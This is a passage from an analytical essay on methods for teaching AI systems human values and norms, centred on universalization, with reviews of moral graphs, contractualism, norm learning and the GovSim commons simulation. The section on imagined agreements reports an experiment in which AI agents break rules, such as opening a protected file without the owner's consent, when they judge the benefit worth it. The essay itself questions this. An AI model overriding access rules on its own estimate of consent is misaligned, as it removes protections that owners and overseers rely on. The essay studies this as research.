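All of these methods start from what people do or say, but Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the brain in *A case for AI alignment being difficult*. She assumes that the human brain contains one or more parts that approximately maximize expected utility, and defines human values by the utility functions of those parts. To judge how well another utility function aligns with human values, we would imagine the best possible world according to that function and ask how desirable that world is by human values.

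Taylor admits that the assumption may be problematic and adopts it to have something definite to work with. Her definition allows for people who misstate what they want. A villager might say she refuses the hook on principle when she actually wants the fish and fears her neighbours' disapproval. A system trained on her statements would learn that she values the principle, although by Taylor's definition she values the fish.

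The definition could also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because evidence about how a brain works might separate a villager's goals from her mistakes where behaviour can't. Researchers would still need a reason to treat one part of the brain as the source of her goals and another as a source of bias. They would also have to decide whether learned norms count as values. Universalizing is one of a child's values if growing up among people who hold back changes what her brain aims for, but not if it changes only what she says and how she behaves in company. Levine and colleagues' experiments with children can't show which of these happens, because they recorded only the children's judgments.

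Taylor also notes that many human values refer to the person who has them. Alice wants food in her own stomach, so someone helping her has to aim for food in Alice's stomach, not his own. An AI system has to make a similar translation, and Taylor thinks nobody has worked out a general theory for doing so. For a universalizing norm, the system would also have to translate the word "everyone". When Ruth asks what would happen if everyone used the hook, she means the people at her lake. A system that orders equipment for her might also need to account for what would happen if every copy of it placed the same order.

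## Ways to learn norms and reasons as well as preferences

If a system that ordered equipment for Ruth could record why she refuses the hook, it wouldn't have to guess at her norm. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to work with records of this kind, which they call thick models of value. A preference ranking can reflect any motive, so it stores an addiction in the same form as a moral conviction. A thick model limits what can count as a value or a norm, and records how one value supports or corrects another. It doesn't specify which values people should hold, much as a grammar restricts the form of sentences but not their content.

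Designers might limit values to criteria that a person sees as part of living well, not just as a means to something else. They might limit norms to rules that a real community practises, or that the people affected could justify to one another. They might also count a new value as progress only if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. A preference ranking can record that a society stopped accepting slavery, but not the reasons that made this more than a change of taste.

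Setting such limits requires moral judgments. Edelman and colleagues give acquiring wealth as an example of a mere means, but a miser might sincerely think that getting rich is part of living well, and somebody has to decide whether to accept his view. They also describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical". The most developed examples they cite come from papers that share authors with theirs, so these aren't independent support.

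They list universalizing as one of the ways of deciding that models of individual preference capture poorly. We could fit a utility function to Ruth's choices by adding a feature to the outcomes, so a thick model has to do more than fit them. It might better predict what she will do at a new lake, or give her a record she can read and correct.

### Principles in plain language

Developers already give language models reasons in the form of written principles. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, constitutional AI. A language model criticizes and revises its answers according to the principles, and the developers train it on the revised versions. The model then judges further answers by the same principles, and the developers use these judgments to train a reward model. The written norm therefore becomes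 a reward function, though people can still read the original text.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes close to the universalizer's question. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic advises it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and look for the best policy for answering them all. The constitution also recommends ideals of universalization, such as the golden rule, as aids to ethical thinking.

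When giving everyone the same answer is dangerous, it is often because a few of them mean harm. In the storm example, every driver who asks about the coast road is harmless, but all 10,000 together would block it. A model that followed Anthropic's advice could tell each driver to draw a number from 1 to 100 and take the coast road only if it is 15 or lower. This is a single answer, so a reward model could score it above both "take the coast road" and "go inland". However, frightened drivers might not obey it.

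Edelman and colleagues doubt that plain text can guide a model reliably. Suppose a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to her. Each of these could count as helpful, and if the developers add "be safe", they may create new conflicts that they can't foresee. But a longer text could explain how its principles bear on one another. Edelman and colleagues accept that law does this through precedents, roles and procedures for interpretation, so the disagreement seems to be about how much structure a text needs, and only tests on trained models could settle it.

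### Interviews and moral graphs

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, added structure by interviewing people. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to deal with a son who won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

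GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If she offered a slogan or a rule, it asked what good the rule was meant to protect, or what she had paid attention to in a similar choice she had made. From her answers it wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One participant wanted the chatbot to consider whether it could help the girl find people with more life experience. The interviews produced cards for 97% of participants, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder".

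To compare the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories in which a person moves from one value to another, then asked participants whether that person had become wiser. The researchers call a value wiser in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one. This may be because the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one, or because it balances the old one against something else. When most participants said the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

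They used PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, to find the winning values. It gives a value a higher score if arrows lead to it from values that score well. Suppose participants agree that B improves on A and that C improves on B. With PageRank's usual settings, A, B and C score in the ratio 1 : 1.85 : 2.57, so C wins even if nobody compared it with A. On the abortion question, women who had considered an abortion named one value more often than any other. As more votes came in, that value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

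About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph, even if others had judged a different value wiser in the vote. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. These answers are good evidence that people with opposing politics can accept such a procedure, at least in the United States, but they don't show that the winning values are wise.

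GPT-4's role in the comparisons is a bigger problem. The researchers had it write each story so that the change of values would look like a gain in wisdom, and participants may have agreed partly because the story was well told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Researchers could measure it by having GPT-4 argue equally well for the opposite change and counting how many people agreed.

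The method could also lose a norm like Ruth's. The interviewer looks for the good that a rule protects, so Ruth might say she cares about the health of the lake. A system that considered only the lake's health could then use one hook, because one hook does no damage. The card would preserve her reason only if it included an instruction to consider whether everyone who wants the hook could use it too.

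Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet tested a model trained on a moral graph. They suggested that human raters or a language model could score how well each answer follows the winning value for the context, and that developers could train a model on these scores. This would again produce a reward function. But if the trained model behaved badly, its developers could look up which card had applied and who had supported it, which they can't do with unexplained comparisons.

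### Imagined agreements

Levine, Franklin and colleagues start from what people would agree to. In their ideal, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Because this is rarely possible, they propose resource-rational contractualism, in which an AI system chooses among less demanding substitutes. The system could ask real people to bargain, simulate their negotiation, universalize, or follow an existing rule.

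They offer a formula for making this choice. Let Δuᵢ be what person i gains from an arrangement, compared with not cooperating. The benefit of the arrangement is the product of everyone's gains, as in Nash's theory of bargaining. The system should choose the method with the highest expected value of

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C,

where C is the cost of using the method, including computing time and the trouble of consulting people.

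At the keen lake, bargaining and universalizing lead to different results. All 21 people want the hook, and the lake can sustain five. If the same five people always got the hooks, the other sixteen would gain nothing and the product of everyone's gains would be zero. If they drew lots every week, each could expect 25/21, or about 1.2, extra fish. They would all presumably agree to the draw. Someone who only compares everyone using the hook with nobody using it would instead forbid it to all of them. Levine, Franklin and colleagues describe universalization as a highly abstracted form of bargaining, and in this case the abstraction leaves the village with 25 fewer fish a week. The draw gives a higher product only if we average each person's gain before we multiply, as we did for Alice and Bob.

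To test the general idea, the researchers used 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In one, the agent could open a protected file on a shared drive when the collaborator who owned it couldn't be reached. In the "easy" half of the stories, breaking the rule did serious harm and brought a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone. In the "hard" half, breaking the rule did little harm and everyone benefited. The researchers counted keeping the rule as correct in every easy story and breaking it as correct in every hard one.

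The researchers gave four language models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) different instructions. Models told to apply rules did well on the easy stories and badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always correct but produced the most text. When the models were told to choose between the two methods according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, they lost little accuracy compared with always negotiating and produced less text.

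The experiment shows that these models could simulate a bargain when told to. It doesn't show that bargaining gives the right answer, because the researchers used the contractualist ideal to decide what was right. They also didn't test universalization, and their bargaining instructions ruled it out, because they had the model assume that its answer wouldn't necessarily set a precedent.

That assumption is hard to defend for a system that runs in thousands of copies. One agent that opens one file may please everyone involved, but if every agent opens protected files whenever it calculates that the owner would consent, the protection will do little, and some of the calculations will be wrong. The owner also hasn't agreed to anything, because the model supplied both sides of the negotiation. Levine, Franklin and colleagues say that real bargaining matters most in new situations with many parties,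 but a system would have to recognize such a situation before it acted.

### Rules inferred from behaviour

A system can also learn norms by watching people who already follow them. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built software agents that do this in a video game. The agents collect apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. A norm is a yes-or-no test of what an agent has done so far, such as "don't take apples from someone else's land" or "if you are a cleaner, clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty".

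The learner assumes that everyone follows roughly the same norms and otherwise pursues their own interests. When agents repeatedly pass up something they would like, a shared norm becomes the likely explanation. Suppose the learner gives a 5% probability to a rule against taking apples from other people's land. It expects an agent to leave such an apple 10% of the time if there is no rule, and 90% of the time if there is. Each apple left alone then multiplies the odds of the rule by 9. Three such apples raise the odds from 1:19 to 729:19, a probability of about 97%.

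In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. The agents followed five of the 68 norms the learner considered possible. On average, it identified 83% of the five, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. That suggests it accepted about thirteen norms, about nine of them false. Some of the false norms were looser or stricter versions of a real one, and others came from coincidences. For example, the learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaner never let it get that dirty. It also doubted a real norm, that farmers must pay the cleaners, because the farmers had trouble catching up with them.

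Pooling evidence from several agents helps to separate a norm from one agent's taste, but not from a taste that all of them share. The learner uses a model of what agents want to calculate what they would do without a norm. If the villagers all avoided the hook because they found it cruel, a learner that assumed they cared only about fish would infer a norm against using it.

Once an agent has learned the norms, it acts on a new reward function, which is its ordinary reward for an act minus a penalty for each norm the act would break. Each penalty is multiplied by the probability that the norm exists. If the penalty for not paying is 10 and the agent is 40% sure that farmers must pay, it subtracts 4, so the formula favours keeping apples worth 5. (In the experiments, agents used simpler methods, such as obeying every norm whose probability passed a threshold.) Mathematically, the formula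 is the redescription we used for Ruth, with the whole history as the outcome. But the agent stores its norms and desires separately, so if it moved to a village with other norms, it could drop the old penalties and still like apples.

An agent that learns norms this way learns whatever the community practises, good or bad. In another experiment, three agents that started with no norms came to share some just by watching one another, and many of these norms served no purpose. An agent also has nothing to learn from when a new hook arrives and nobody has decided how to treat it. Universalization could help there, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan leave reasoning about the purpose of norms to future work.

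### A prompt to universalize

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tried telling language models what would happen if everyone did the same. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the fish never run out and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake. In two other versions with the same mathematics, the agents share a pasture or pollute a river.

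Most of the fifteen models ruined the resource within a few months. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full twelve months in 53% of runs. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a stated sustainable amount, the resource would shrink the next month. With this addition, the resource lasted four months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units, about a quarter of the possible 120.

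The sentence prompted the agents to imagine everyone doing the same, but it also gave them the sustainable limit. Other results suggest that the limit may have mattered more. Models that were better at calculating it kept the resource going longer, and when the researchers asked models to choose a catch without any discussion, the models chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. To find out which part mattered more, researchers could give one group of agents only the limit and another only the question "What if everyone did that?"

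Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. Large models such as GPT-4-turbo sustained the fish stock with or without the added sentence, while small models failed without it. This also fits the idea that the sentence mainly supplied a calculation the small models couldn't do. Both papers tested models that developers have since replaced, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. More recently, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studied how agents govern themselves in GovSim, and other researchers have examined elected leaders, reputation and punishment among language-model agents.

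GovSim also doesn't test the judgment that sets universalization apart from concern about harm, because a single greedy agent does some damage. If one agent takes 11 tons while the others take 10, only 49 tons remain and next month starts with 98. Even a selfish agent has reason to hold back if it wants fish next year. A closer test would put a model in Ruth's position, where one hook is harmless, and vary how many others want one.

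### Training on a Kantian utility

Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, built universalization into training. They took two utility functions from economics, one for a selfish player and one for *homo moralis*, who also counts what she would get if the other player acted as she does. They calculated the best choices under each function in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, and trained a language model on these choices. They wanted to find out whether a small set of such examples could make models behave in recognizably different ways.

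In this method the norm is a utility function from the start, so nobody has to infer it from human behaviour. The developer chooses k, the weight on universalizing. But the model learns only from the choices that follow from the function, and these depend on what the player expects. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and both players moving at once, a *homo moralis* with a k of 0.4 should cooperate if she thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is below 1/3, and defect if she thinks it is higher. If every example assumed a chance of 20%, they would all show cooperation, and the model could learn to always cooperate. That rule would fit the examples perfectly, but it would be wrong whenever the player thinks the chance is above 1/3.

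Lu, Chen and Hansen used one fixed set of expectations in their examples, so this problem could arise in their training too. Examples with many different expectations would help a model learn the function behind the choices. But they wouldn't teach the form of universalization that ordinary people seem to use, because *homo moralis* ignores whether others want to act as she does.

### Agents that don't universalize

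A model trained to hold back may have to share a resource with models that aren't. Piatti and colleagues had four GPT-4o agents spend three months working out how to share, then added a fifth that was told to maximize its own profit and didn't know what the others had agreed. With the newcomer, the share of runs that lasted all twelve months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total per agent fell from 66 units to 35. None of these agents had the universalization sentence, so the result shows how fragile ordinary cooperation was but doesn't show how universalizers would cope.

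A simple calculation suggests that universalizers could do badly. Suppose four of them each take a fifth of the sustainable catch every month, and the newcomer takes three times as much as each of them. In the first month they take 10 tons each and the newcomer takes 30. That leaves 30 of the lake's 100 tons, which double to 60. The stock keeps shrinking by 40% a month and collapses after about half a year. By then each universalizer has caught about 24 tons and the newcomer about 71, although all five could have caught 120 tons each in a full year. The four could save the lake by cutting their catch to 5 tons each, but they would then be giving up half their share to make up for the newcomer's greed.

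The outcome may be less bad if the agents can talk. In one of Piatti and colleagues' runs, the newcomer started with a large catch and reduced it after discussions with the others. Curvo and colleagues mixed a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, and found that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave more like them. But nobody had told the weaker model to be greedy, so it may have needed only a good example.

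A universalizer can also choose a conditional rule, such as taking 10 tons only as long as the others do. The lake would survive if everyone followed this rule, so it passes her test, just as unconditional restraint does. It protects her from being the only one to hold back, and it gives a newcomer who cares about later months a reason to behave, but it won't save the lake from a newcomer who doesn't care about them. The rule works in GovSim because the agents learn what everyone caught each month. At Ruth's lake, nobody would ever find out who had used a hook, so her neighbours couldn't respond.
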